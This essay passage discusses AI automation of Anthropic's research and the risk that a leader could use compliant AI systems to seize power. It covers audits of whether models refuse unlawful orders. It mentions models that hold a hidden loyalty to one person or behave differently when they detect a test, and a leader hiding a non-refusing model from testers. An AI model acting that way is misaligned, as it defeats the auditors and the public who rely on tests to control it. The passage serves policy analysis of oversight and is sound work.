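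Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Those models might exaggerate Claude's contribution, or count a task as led by Claude when a person had made the important choices. The company also had mixed motives, since a high figure could impress investors but alarm regulators. If the method stayed the same each time, the increase in the figure would be more trustworthy than the figure itself, unless a newer model rated the same work more generously.

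Anthropic's researchers still choose what to work on and supervise the results, so the 26 percent doesn't mean that the company could do without a quarter of them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a possible future in which people keep control of the direction while AI multiplies their output, and it considers itself on that path. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In November it moved engineers from capabilities to safety and security, which also suggests that it needed people for both kinds of work.

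Human review has also become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If Claude did 80 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only five times as fast. For now, this bottleneck could make staff more powerful. If 50 reviewers had to approve everything Claude writes, they could stop the whole company by refusing, and 50 people can agree on a plan more easily than 1,000.

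But a company that depends on 50 reviewers has a strong reason to automate their work too. In Anthropic's scenario, a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff would refuse to help its leader seize power. If he kept 100 people at random, about 30 would refuse, but if he kept the 100 he trusted most, perhaps none would. The number of remaining staff therefore matters less than who chooses them and whether outsiders can talk to them.

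### Whether AI systems could refuse instead

If AI systems replace the people who might have refused, the systems could refuse instead, as Forethought's proposed rules against helping with a coup would require. A system that reliably followed these rules would have no shares or career to lose, and would not wait to see whether 29 others refused first.

AI systems would also be less independent of one another than people are. If 1,000 employees each independently have a 1 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order, at least one of them is almost certain to refuse. If the company instead uses 1,000 copies of one model that all respond in the same way, and the model has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that no copy refuses is 99 percent, and running more copies would not lower it.

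Someone therefore has to verify in advance that the model would refuse unlawful orders. An auditor could give it 300 varied ones. If it refused them all, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that it would obey fewer than 1 percent of orders like those. The test wouldn't rule out a hidden loyalty to one person, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Auditors might learn more by reading the model's reasoning, but only if companies avoid the designs that Balesni and his colleagues warned about.

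Forethought wants several independent groups to run such tests, and METR or a public agency could be among them. The testers would have to test the models the company uses internally and repeat the tests whenever the company retrained them. A leader could still show the testers a model that refuses and secretly use another that doesn't. He would have to hide the second model's computing power and records, and the employees who run the computers would be best placed to notice.
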